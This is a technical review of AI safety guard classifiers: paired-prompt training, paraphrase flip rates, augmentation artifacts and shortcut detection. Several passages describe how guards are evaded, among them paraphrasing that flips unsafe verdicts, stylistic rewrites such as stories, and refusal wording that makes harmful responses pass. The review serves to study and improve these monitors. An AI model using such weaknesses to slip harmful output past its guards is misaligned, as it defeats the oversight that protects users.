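*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures reliance on words more directly, using harmless prompts that contain one, two or three words typical of prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). The false-positive rate of the Granite guard rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from 0% to 3.5%. LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, had no false positives. Neither did ShieldGemma, but a guard that rarely flags anything will also rarely flag harmless prompts. In HaloGuard's comparison, a ShieldGemma model had an F1 of only 57.3 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which most guards scored above 97.

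### How much of the result comes from pairing

HaloGuard's developers call paired prompts their main defence against reliance on keywords, but they never train the same model without the pairs. Their corpus also includes disguised attacks, ordinary requests and 7,685 examples added to correct earlier false positives, and they calibrate a separate threshold for each label. Any of these could have reduced over-blocking. A developer's report like this can show that a guard trained on paired prompts works at a scale of more than a million records, but not how much the pairing contributed. To find out, the developers could retrain the guard after replacing the harmless prompts in the pairs with an equal number of unpaired harmless prompts on the same topics.

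The experiment with indirectly worded requests in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* is closer to such a test, because it compared guards trained with and without the harmless rewrites. But the cue was a way of phrasing requests, not a dangerous topic.

Lenin and colleagues report more direct evidence from matched pairs. They first trained HaloGuard 2.0, which checks a language model's responses as the model writes them, on 478,532 responses organised by the same written policy as HaloGuard 1.0. They then tested it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one harmless and one harmful, and it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. Its classifications depended mostly on the prompt. This could happen because nearly all the harmful responses in the training data were harmful from the first word, so the guard did not have to learn to use the text that followed.

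In their first attempt at a fix, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as harmless without adding matching harmful ones. This halved the false-positive rate, but the share of harmful responses that the guard caught fell by 17 percentage points. They infer that the guard had begun to treat whole topics as safe.

They then built 106,043 new responses, pairing every harmless response with a harmful one that answers the same prompt in similar words and at similar length. With this data, false positives across six benchmarks fell from 1,465 to 912, and average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6. On responses to XSTest prompts, F1 rose by 17.4 points but was still 9.3 points below the best competitor.

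Two other choices contributed to these gains. The developers based the new examples partly on the guard's errors on the same six benchmarks. They excluded copies of the test items, but the training still targeted the guard's weak spots on those benchmarks. They also averaged the guard's weights from before and after the extra training. In an earlier round, retraining without averaging had lowered the score from 72.8 to 69.1.

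Success on pairs can be misleading. In an early version of the paired data, different language models wrote the two halves of each pair. Training on this data raised the share of held-out pairs the guard judged correctly from 13.9% to 88%, but raised its average F1 on the six benchmarks by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the guard learning to recognise which model had written a response. In the final version, the same model writes both halves.

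## Tests with paraphrased text

Two texts with the same meaning can differ in many ways, and a rewrite that targets one cue covers only one of them. Paraphrase tests cover more because researchers reword the whole text.

Some people reword a text without thinking about the classifier, while others do it to evade detection and can keep trying until a version gets through. Evasion does much more damage than ordinary rewording. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, automatically altered texts to fool four toxicity classifiers and succeeded on between 33% and 69% of the texts.

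The label flip rate falls somewhere between the two, because it counts a text if any one of its paraphrases reverses the verdict. If each of n paraphrases does so independently with probability q, the rate is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each paraphrase independently has a 7% chance of changing the verdict, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 52%. A flip rate of one half can therefore mean that a single rewording seldom changes the verdict, but that a person who tries ten often gets a different one.

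### Ordinary rewording

Rewording the text around the part under judgment has small effects. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that check each action an AI agent is about to take. They reworded the user's English request in six ways, left the action unchanged, and compared the results with a placebo that changed only the request's spaces. Rewording changed general-purpose models' verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the placebo did, although one purpose-built guard averaged 3.5 points. Translating the request into other languages had larger effects. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added text that changed only the tone around a model's reply. This reversed at most 2.1% of the verdicts of any of eight safety judges (models that grade whether a reply is harmful).

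Rewording the judged text itself can matter much more. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model recast 100 model responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. New human labels agreed almost perfectly with the old ones. But when the responses were rewritten as stories, the judge from the HarmBench benchmark missed 18 of the 50 harmful ones instead of 6, ShieldGemma missed 35 instead of 25, and WildGuard missed 6 instead of 1. LLaMA Guard missed one fewer, but wrongly flagged three more harmless responses. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

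Commercial services changed their verdicts even more often in Achara and Chhabra (2025), *Watching the AI Watchdogs*. Translating one sentence of a comment into German and back had little effect on the four services they tested, but paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 changed most "unsafe" verdicts from three of the services to "safe". After paraphrasing, OpenAI's service flagged only 35% of the political Reddit comments it had originally flagged.

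Some of these reversals were correct because the paraphrase was no longer harmful. Achara and Chhabra read the paraphrases of 100 harmful Reddit comments and found that 16 were no longer harmful. If the same share applies to the flagged comments, this explains at most about a quarter of the reversals.

### Six guard models

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured this instability and tried to remove it through training. They tested a large and a small version of three open guard models, LLaMA Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. Each guard scores responses from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe) and flags those below 0.5. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Both are refusals, but the second contains the word "unsafe".

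The texts came from Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model. It answered prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, and then paraphrased its own answers. The researchers used the same model to check whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, and discarded those that failed.

They split the label flip rate by the guard's score for the original response. A score up to 0.25 counts as confidently unsafe, 0.75 or more as confidently safe, and anything between as ambiguous. Depending on the guard, 36% to 75% of confidently unsafe verdicts flipped under at least one paraphrase, compared with under 1% of confidently safe verdicts for every guard.

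The contrast is striking, but the first range probably rests on very few responses. The paper doesn't give the group sizes, but 35.71% and 53.12% match 5 out of 14 and 17 out of 32. A small, polite model rarely writes responses that a guard classifies as harmful with high confidence.

Some of the flips may also be correct because the paraphrase changed the meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs, human ratings agreed with only 64% of the pairs that Qwen accepted as equivalent. A stricter confidence cut-off raised this to 83% but rejected most of the equivalent pairs. The main text's figure of over 90% applies to easier conditions. The sentence pairs are a hard test, since only a quarter of them were equivalent. If nine in ten of Qwen's own paraphrases keep the meaning and its error rates are the same, about 98% of those it accepts keep the meaning. Even then, about one in six sets of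 ten paraphrases would contain at least one that changed the meaning, and one is enough to count as a flip.

Some of the paper's examples are doubtful because the paraphrase may change the meaning. "Don't let anyone in" scored 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" scored 0.90, but the second sentence forbids less than the first. Another pair turns a bureaucratic sentence about returning to "national jurisdictions" into "They should go back to their own country", a familiar insult. The score fell from 0.50 to 0.02, but a human moderator might also judge the two sentences differently.

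The instability also appears with hand-written paraphrases, so bad rewording isn't its only cause. Pinneri and Louizos wrote and checked a set of refusals and a set of expressions of agreement. The larger LLaMA Guard gave every refusal an average score of at least 0.95. Severe failures were rare, but for at least one prompt, "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" scored 0.99 lower than the standard refusal.

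### Training on agreement between paraphrases

The training method needs no human labels. For each set of paraphrases, the program computes the guard's current scores p₁ to pₙ and combines them into one target score t. It then adjusts the guard to reduce

loss = average of |pᵢ − t| over the set

so that every version moves toward the same score. This extends the pairing loss for swapped identity terms from two texts to a whole set.

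Like the token gap, this loss does not depend on how high the scores are. The choice of target therefore matters a great deal, and the obvious choice, the average, worked badly. If five versions of a response score 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.95 and 0.97, the guard flags the three lowest, but the average is 0.56, so training teaches it to pass all five.

Averaging gave some of the lowest flip rates in the experiment, but Pinneri and Louizos found that it did so by pushing scores upward, until some guards no longer scored any response as confidently unsafe. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of responses with human safety labels, fell slightly. Using the median instead was no better for accuracy.

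Their alternative, the skew-aware target, takes account of how the scores are spread:

1. Convert each score to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out the differences near 0 and 1.
2. Find the quartiles q₁, q₂ and q₃ of the log-odds and compute the skew, (q₁ + q₃ − 2q₂) / (q₃ − q₁).
3. If a few versions score much safer than the rest, use a low target, such as the 25th percentile. If a few score much less safe, use a high one, such as the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetric, use a target slightly below the middle, such as the 40th percentile.

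In the example, the skew is 0.77 and the target is 0.30, so the guard learns to flag all five versions. The method mostly follows the larger cluster of scores, although Pinneri and Louizos call it conservative. With scores of 0.03, 0.05, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the target is 0.70, while the plain average is 0.44. If the two low-scoring versions state the harm openly, the guard learns to miss it. The procedure cannot correct a mistake that the guard makes on most versions of a text.

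### Flip rates and accuracy after training

The table gives the label flip rate for each group of original responses, and accuracy on BeaverTails, before and after training with the skew-aware target. All figures are percentages.

| Guard model | Flips, confidently unsafe | Flips, ambiguous | Flips, confidently safe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 50.0 → 22.2 | 83.3 → 60.8 | 0.25 → 0.56 | 72.5 → 74.5 |
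| LLaMA Guard 1B | 75.0 → 7.3 | 76.9 → 46.3 | 0.80 → 0.96 | 68.7 → 72.0 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0 → 0.0 | 23.6 → 15.8 | 0.06 → 0.00 | 80.8 → 82.9 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7 → 9.0 | 48.6 → 36.2 | 0.77 → 0.44 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 → 5.3 | 50.0 → 42.5 | 0.58 → 0.28 | 47.7 → 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 → 3.0 | 51.4 → 16.2 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 48.0 → 49.1 |

Accuracy rose for five of the six guards, and the average gain across all six was 1.6 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of about 2.5%. A guard that had only become more permissive would probably not have gained accuracy this way. ShieldGemma was wrong more than half the time both before and after training, so its consistency is of little use.

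Pinneri and Louizos report a 58% reduction in the flip rate, from 36.1% to 14.9%. This figure averages over the three groups and the six guards, so it gives the few confidently unsafe responses as much weight as the many confidently safe ones. It also changes when responses move from one group to another. Pinneri and Louizos show this with temperature scaling, a standard method that divides the log-odds by a constant to make a model less confident. Temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5, so it never changes a verdict, but it cut the average flip rate from 36.1% to 21.1%. Many stable responses moved from the confidently safe group into the ambiguous group, which made the ambiguous group look more stable.

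The paper's appendix avoids this problem by splitting the responses at the 0.5 threshold. Among responses that the guards originally flagged, the average flip rate fell from 68% to 45%. Among responses they originally passed, it rose for five of the six guards, from 1.6% to 2.6% on average. The guards probably passed many more responses than they flagged. For LLaMA Guard 8B, the flip rate fell from 59.1% to 50.0% on flagged responses and rose from 0.54% to 1.59% on passed ones. If this guard originally flagged fewer than about a tenth of the responses, and training didn't change that share, it gave inconsistent verdicts on more responses after training than before.

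### Styles absent from training

Pinneri and Louizos also tested whether the training carried over to styles absent from the training data. They rewrote responses as Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. They report significantly lower flip rates on these styles, but their results only partly support that claim.

| Guard model | Flips, confidently unsafe (%) | Flips, ambiguous (%) | Flips, confidently safe (%) |
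|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 58.3 → 37.0 | 84.2 → 74.6 | 6.5 → 10.0 |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 84.8 → 27.3 | 91.3 → 82.3 | 13.3 → 17.0 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 20.0 → 16.7 | 68.9 → 72.0 | 18.9 → 26.9 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.3 → 16.7 | 88.1 → 78.4 | 49.4 → 30.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3 → 18.2 | 84.4 → 56.0 | 9.7 → 4.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.5 → 25.0 | 90.7 → 56.3 | 11.5 → 10.2 |

After training, every guard flipped its confidently unsafe verdicts less often. Both versions of LLaMA Guard and the larger Granite Guardian flipped their confidently safe verdicts more often, which makes them more likely to block harmless text written in an unusual style. Flip rates were also many times higher than for ordinary paraphrases, both before and after training. ShieldGemma improved in every group, but before training it tended to pass almost everything.

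Even these styles are a limited test of generalisation, because training and test paraphrases may share stylistic traces. Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge this and recommend testing on variants written by people.

### Whether removing one cue protects against rewording

Developers who use counterfactual augmentation usually target one cue, such as an identity term or a dialect. There is little reason to expect this to make verdicts much more stable under paraphrase. If a paraphrase changes ten independent cues that affect the score equally, removing one cue's influence reduces the typical score change by only about 5%, because the changes partly cancel and their combined size grows with the square root of their number.

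Work on toxicity classifiers supports the narrower point that removing one cue can leave another in place. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Improve Model Robustness through Secondary Attribute Counterfactuals?*, distinguished comments that attack a group from comments that only describe an attack. Perspective API flagged both their example of an attack, "Seeking transgender rights is extreme", and their example of a description, "Transgender rights activists are labeled extremists". If comments about one group are more often attacks, swapping group names alone can teach the classifier to ignore a distinction it needs.

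Their method therefore trains on templates that vary both features. One part of the objective keeps the score the same when the group changes, and another pushes the scores apart when a description becomes an attack. On real comments, the new classifier ranked toxic comments above harmless ones more reliably than an ordinary BERT model, with gains of 2% to 7% for individual groups, though only four gains were statistically significant. It was worse than a classifier trained only with swapped group names at judging attacks on women, LGBT people and disabled people. The study didn't test paraphrases.

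*Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (Balashankar, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by much the same team, addresses the question more directly, but uses film reviews and pairs of similar questions. The team trained a sentiment classifier on eight kinds of rewrite, then repeated the training with one kind left out and tested on that kind. The error rates below are for rewrites of film reviews.

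| Kind of rewrite in the test | No rewrites in training (%) | All kinds except this one (%) | All eight kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restructured sentence | 18.3 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| Changed word | 21.4 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| Added negation | 19.1 | 11.2 | 2.2 |
| Inserted phrase | 17.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Average of all eight kinds | 19.2 | 9.4 | 1.9 |

Training on seven other kinds of rewrite provided a little over half of the benefit on average, and slightly less than half for restructured sentences, which are the closest to paraphrases. This is encouraging for varied augmentation, but it is weaker evidence about augmentation aimed at a single cue. One language model wrote all eight kinds of rewrite, so some of the benefit may come from patterns in that model's writing. Many of the rewrites also changed the correct label, which a paraphrase shouldn't do.

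There are very few direct tests on harmful content. The nearest is Sen and colleagues' synonym test. In it, BERT lost more accuracy on reworded hate speech if it had trained on label-flipping edits, although such edits improved its scores on data from new sources. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* compares defences against deliberate evasion, and data augmentation worked best on ToxiGen but not on the Wikipedia comments. *An Effective, Robust and Fairness-aware Hate Speech Detection Framework* (2024) tested its classifier on altered hate speech, but it made the test texts with the same methods used to augment the training data, so the results don't show how the classifier handles other kinds of rewording.

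No published study appears to have trained a harmful-content classifier on text with swapped group names or rewritten dialect and then measured how often general paraphrasing changes its labels. The experiment would take few resources. A developer could train one classifier with the rewrites and one without, run both on the same human-checked paraphrases, and compare how many labels change from harmful to harmless and from harmless to harmful.

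### Text from newer language models

Language models now write many of the texts that classifiers judge, as well as many of the paraphrases in these tests. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight hate-speech classifiers on 7,838 texts about 34 identity groups. Six language models wrote the texts, and the researchers labelled them. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.864 on the whole set, and most classifiers did better on these texts than on a comparable set of human posts.

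Some classifiers scored much lower on texts from GPT-4 than on texts from GPT-3.5. Perspective's F1 score fell from 0.878 to 0.621, and that of OpenAI's own moderation service fell from 0.905 to 0.658. TweetHate, the best classifier overall, barely changed (0.840 and 0.824).

Much of the drop came from false positives. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, sometimes to praise a group emphatically, while GPT-3.5 did so in 17%. Perspective correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. The classifiers had learned swearing as a surface cue from human posts, where it more often accompanies abuse, but GPT-4 used it differently. Shen and colleagues also found that GPT-4's vocabulary was more varied and its sentences harder to read.

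They conclude that developers must keep updating classifiers as language models change. The evidence for a trend is weak because it comes from one pair of models, both now several generations old. The prompts may also explain some of the profanity, because the researchers obtained many of the texts by instructing the models to drop their usual restraint. Harmless texts from current models could be easier or harder for these classifiers to judge, and a developer would have to collect new samples to find out.

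## Inspections of augmented data for new artifacts

Language models write many of the rewrites that developers train on, so a flaw in one model's rewriting can end up in thousands of training texts. If the flaw is more common under one label, the classifier can learn it as a new cue. Reviewers can catch some bad rewrites by reading them individually, like the ungrammatical Dutch swaps or the edits that left a sexist sentence sexist. Artifacts are harder to spot because each text can be fluent and correctly labelled. Finding them requires comparing many texts with different labels.

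### Rewriting on one side only

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes an artifact introduced by augmentation. A guard trained only on English missed many more harmful prompts once they were translated, so an early design added translations of only the harmful prompts. The resulting model classified harmless Chinese sentences, including one about the nice weather, as harmful with near-certainty.

If a developer translates only the 320 harmful comments from the earlier example into Chinese, every Chinese comment in the training set is harmful. Translating all 1,000 comments makes the harmful share 0.32 in both languages.

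HaloGuard's developers therefore translated each harmful prompt together with its harmless twin into about 45 languages besides English. They call the fix "only partial". The table shows what share of the training texts in each language group is harmful, and how often the two finished models flag harmless prompts.

| Language group | Harmful share of training texts (%) | False-positive rate, 0.8B model (%) | False-positive rate, 4B model (%) |
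|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4 | 22.1 | 16.1 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4 | 22.5 | 17.6 |
| Arabic script | 27.7 | 22.9 | 17.8 |
| European languages and Hebrew | 26.7 | 16.2 | 12.7 |
| Indic | 28.7 | 68.5 | 60.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1 | 62.7 | 52.6 |

Whether the fix worked for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic depends on which English figure is the right baseline. The developers compare the rates for these languages with 4.3%, their English result on other benchmarks, and conclude that the models still over-flag. Compared with the English row of the same table, almost no penalty remains.

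The last two rows are much worse and probably describe only Hindi and Thai. The PolyGuardPrompts test set has 17 languages, of which one is Indic and one Southeast Asian. Weighting each row by its number of languages in that set gives 23.9% for the smaller model, which matches the overall average the developers report.

The developers blame the low share of harmful training texts in these two groups, but their own figures show lower shares in three other groups that do far better. A low share should make a guard flag fewer prompts, not more. The smaller model also misses more harmful prompts in these two groups (5.8% and 8.7%, against at most 2% elsewhere), so it seems to be bad at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones there, which is a different problem from reacting to the script. The developers held back more of the training data for languages with few resources, which may be part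 of the reason.

The developers give no false-positive rate for the early one-sided design, so outsiders can't tell how much translating both sides helped. Translating both sides without limits also created a new imbalance. Harmless translations grew to 65.6% of the data, and the guard began to miss harmful prompts in English. The developers then capped how many texts each language could contribute per subcategory, which reduced the share of harmless translations to 44.7%.

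### Rewriters that refuse

A developer who asks for rewrites of both harmful and harmless examples may not get both, because many language models decline to rewrite harmful text. HaloGuard's translators typically refused 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts per language, and more in languages with few resources.

Suppose a developer asks a model to toggle the cue in all 1,000 comments, and the model refuses half of the 320 harmful ones. The copies then consist of 160 harmful and 680 harmless comments, a harmful share of 0.19, compared with 0.32 among the originals. Machine phrasing now predicts harmlessness. A developer who checked only the original cue would conclude that the rewriting had worked, because in this example the harmful share over originals and copies together is equal with and without the cue (240 of 920 in each case, or 0.26). At refusal rates of 5% and 20%, the effect would be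 smaller, with harmful shares of 0.31 and 0.27 among the copies.

Discarding half of the harmless copies at random would restore the 0.32 but lose 340 usable texts. The remaining harmful copies would still be milder than the originals, since a model probably refuses to rewrite the worst comments most often, and counting labels wouldn't reveal this.

Unnoticed refusals do more damage because they enter the training data as examples. Sen and colleagues found ChatGPT's refusals labeled as hate speech. HaloGuard's developers found a Swahili refusal labeled harmless, which their filter had missed because it looked for English phrases. Their replacement filter uses a multilingual model to embed each text and compares it with 16 standard refusals in several languages. Refusals had similarity scores between 0.85 and 0.95 and genuine translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so a cut-off of 0.72 separates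 them.

Weak translators also produced repetitive text. More than 27% of one provider's Yoruba output was the same words repeated in a loop. The refusal filter doesn't catch such text, so the developers added a second filter that measures repetition.

### Refusal wording in response data

A guard that screens a model's responses can pick up a related artifact, an association between refusal and harmlessness. Developers usually get harmless responses to harmful prompts from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and harmful responses from models without it. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted the labels in two widely used training sets. None of the 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix is labeled "harmful", and 114 of the 19,750 in GR-Train are.

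A response can be harmful even if it contains refusal wording, but training on these sets does little to teach a guard that. Feng and colleagues tested nine guards on pairs of harmful responses that were identical except that one included refusal wording. The refusal wording changed the verdict of WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, to harmless for 38% of the harmful responses in one test set, compared with under 1% for neutral wording of similar length. For two guards trained on GR-Train, it changed 16% and 22% of verdicts, compared with 5% to 6% for neutral wording. LLaMA Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose makers haven't published their training data, had the same weakness. Smaller models were generally more affected than larger ones from the same family.

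Two guards trained on data from Aegis 2 did much better. Refusal wording reversed 5% to 6% of their verdicts, about as many as neutral wording did. Aegis 2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses that do more than refuse, either by explaining the harm, offering an alternative, or steering the conversation elsewhere, so its safe responses are less alike on the surface.

This comparison supports using varied data but doesn't prove that the variety made the difference, because the guards also differ in their underlying models and the rest of their training. Retraining one guard with and without the extra responses would settle it. Feng and colleagues instead looked for a fix that needs no retraining. They identified a small set of internal components that respond to refusal wording and suppressed them, which cut the average reversal rate of seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards still recognised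 genuine refusals almost as well as before.

### Edits that strengthen an existing shortcut

Human editors leave artifacts, as machines do. In theory, edits that change only one relevant feature teach a classifier to ignore the others. Joshi and He tested this on sentence pairs that Kaushik and colleagues' crowdworkers had edited. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

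A known shortcut in this kind of data is that a second sentence with "no" or "not" usually contradicts the first, and adding "not" is one of the easiest ways to create a contradiction. Joshi and He found that most pairs with such a negation were already contradictions in the unedited data, and that the share was even larger in the edited data. They tested classifiers on pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions. Training on the edited data gave 49.6% accuracy on one such test and 55.7% on another, compared with 57.5% and 63.3% for the same amount of unedited data. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 4.6 points, but the edited data gave lower accuracy on both tests.

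A second shortcut also grew stronger in the data. When nearly all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first, the second tends to be labeled as following from the first, and small edits produce many such pairs. No harm from this could be measured, since both classifiers scored under 10% on the pairs designed to expose the shortcut.

Joshi and He also sorted the edits by type and trained a RoBERTa classifier on one type at a time. Each row of the table uses 1,400 training examples. The columns show percent accuracy on test pairs with a particular type of edit.

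| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on inserted words raised accuracy on other insertions by more than four points but lowered it on changed negations by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases, the broadest type of edit, generalized best to other types. The pattern is weaker in the second dataset, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. In that dataset, training on replaced words improved accuracy on every type of edit, although training on changed negations slightly lowered it on two other types.

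With the number of examples fixed, Joshi and He found that accuracy on sentence pairs from a different source rose as they added more types of edit. Adding more edits of the same types helped less and less. Edited sentence pairs beat unedited ones only below about 2,000 examples, and on the yes-or-no questions, adding more edited data made results on a new source worse. A stronger starting model also reduced the benefit. On the new source, edits raised BERT from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is within the noise, but lowered RoBERTa from 73.8% to 70.0%.

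Neither dataset concerns harmful content, but crowdworkers strengthened an existing shortcut in the same way when they made sexist posts harmless by deleting the word for women.

### Counting labels per feature

The basic way to find an artifact is to list features of the texts and count the labels for each. The result is often reported as an odds ratio, where 1 means that the feature does not predict the label. Among the original 1,000 comments, the odds that a comment is harmful are 160 to 40, or 4, with the cue and 160 to 640, or 0.25, without it, so the odds ratio is 16. For machine phrasing after the refusals, the odds are 160 to 680 among the copies and 320 to 680 among the originals, so the odds ratio is 0.5.

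The ranking matters because a dataset has thousands of features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* found that, in sentence-pair data, a standard measure of association ranked common word pairs such as "a man" and "there is" near the top. An adjusted measure favoured pairs such as "is outdoors", where more than 80% of the examples have the same label.

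Counts can also be hard to interpret. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021) trained hate-speech classifiers on large amounts of generated hate speech and listed the words most associated with hate before and after augmentation. The generated tweets contained hateful terms that the original data lacked, and repeated others far more often. The paper treats this as a benefit because it gives the classifier more distinctive word statistics to learn from. The same statistics could equally make a classifier depend on slurs, and the paper concedes that existing models have a limited grasp of sarcasm and implicit hate. *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection* (2023) examined generated data for this kind of problem and found that it had unpredictable effects on classifiers' reliance on particular words and did not reliably improve performance.

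A developer who counts only listed features will miss any others. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) finds unlisted features by checking which of a classifier's weights depend on a single dataset. The classifiers detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity and are trained on 18 datasets. Fomin retrains without each dataset in turn and computes, for each feature, the lowest ratio of the new weight to the old one. If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 when one dataset is removed, its ratio is 0.1, and it mostly served to recognise that dataset. Depending on the model, 28% to 44% of the most important features were such shortcuts. A separate classifier could also identify a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time.

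Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset often reveals the label. Augmented data can have the same problem if one model writes mostly harmless copies. A developer could apply Fomin's procedure to augmented data by leaving out one rewriter's texts at a time.

### From a count to a test of the classifier

A feature may predict the label in the data without the classifier using it. UNMASK, a program for finding shortcuts, therefore adds a test of the classifier itself. As Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe it, the process has four steps:

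1. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The program counts the labels for each pattern, keeps those with a reliable association, and repeats the count on a separate part of the data.
3. For each remaining pattern, a language model edits texts so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The code confirms the first condition and a second language model judges the other.
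4. The program compares the classifier's scores on the original and the edited text. If the probability of the associated label reliably falls, the classifier uses the pattern.

The last two steps amount to a paired audit with label-preserving rewrites. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the label.

On sentence pairs, 625 proposals were reduced to ten patterns, including the negation and shared-word shortcuts. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, about 10, failed the test on both models, and Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong association doesn't guarantee use. But the pattern may be too rare to test well. It occurs in only 1% of the examples with its label, and removing it lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points, more than removing some of the patterns that passed.

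On Civil Comments, the program selected ten patterns, and both models used all of them. Seven concern social groups or prejudice, such as religious words and terms for sexual orientation. The other three are frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot". Removing religious words lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 points. This is an upper limit because the edits remove all the listed patterns in a comment at once, so some of the drop may come from removing an insult in the same comment. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still affected BERT.

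The largest fall, 67 points, was for insults. It's debatable whether these count as shortcuts, since an insult is often the reason a comment is toxic. As Eisenstein argued, we can't determine from statistics which features ought to matter. UNMASK narrows down the candidates, but a person still has to review them.

To repair the classifier, Ravuru and Srivastava used UNMASK's patterns to sort comments into groups, then retrained the last layer on equal numbers from each group. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identities, and reported the worst of the 16 results. For BERT, this worst result rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand. Grouping by the ten single words most associated with toxicity gave 64.8%, because those words were all insults,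 with no identity terms. UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight identities and missed "male" and "female".

A different repair method reversed the order, with the simple word list at 69.3% and UNMASK's patterns at 66.0%. The patterns made the classifier better on harmless comments about every identity but worse on toxic ones, so the repair had overcorrected.

UNMASK has a serious gap for rewritten data because every pattern must be a line of code, and Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that topic and style can't be expressed that way. It would probably miss the machine phrasing in the 1,000 comments unless that phrasing changed something countable, such as the length of the text. Their experiments also don't include counterfactually augmented training data.

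### Safeguards and how far anyone has tested them

Developers now use several precautions against artifacts, and HaloGuard combines most of them. The HaloGuard report includes no experiment that removes one precaution and keeps the rest, so the evidence for each has to come mainly from other sources.

Generating both harmful and harmless examples has the best support, from the experiment that trained a guard on indirectly worded requests with and without the harmless ones. The same writer also needs to produce both kinds, because a guard can otherwise learn to tell the writers apart, as HaloGuard 2.0 apparently did at first.

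Splitting the data by concept, so that a prompt and its relatives stay together, gives a fairer test score but doesn't improve the guard. The test prompts also still come from the same generator as the training prompts and share its patterns, which can inflate the score. In Fomin's tests, one classifier had an AUC (the chance that a random malicious prompt scores above a random harmless one) of 0.997 on held-out prompts from familiar datasets, but 0.912 on datasets absent from training. Across four underlying models, the loss was between 8 and 16.5 points, and several standard remedies, including reweighting and adversarial training, didn't eliminate it. A developer therefore needs test texts from another source to find out whether an augmented classifier has learned its rewriter's style.

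Label checks catch rewrites that have become harmful or stopped being harmful, but the checker can be wrong. HaloGuard uses a second language model to check that each harmful translation still makes the same request. In a trial on Amharic, the checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that the developers' review found to be accurate, so they switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. For those languages, only the filters for refusals and repetition remain.

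Another weakness of the check is that the developers apply it only to harmful translations, because a softened harmless request is still harmless. But if softened wording remains only in examples labeled harmless, vagueness becomes a weak sign of harmlessness. The developers don't say whether they looked for this. Applying the check to harmless translations too would prevent it.

Style matching tries to make generated text resemble what people write, under both labels. HaloGuard's generator tends to write longer prompts than its developers request, even when it imitates real ones, so they ask for shorter prompts to compensate and have a model rewrite some of the results in a less polished voice. Translators must first name the tone of the original and then keep to it, because they otherwise turn slang into formal prose, much as rewriters of African American English drift towards the standard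 variety. These steps are sensible, but the developers report no measurement of whether the finished styles match.

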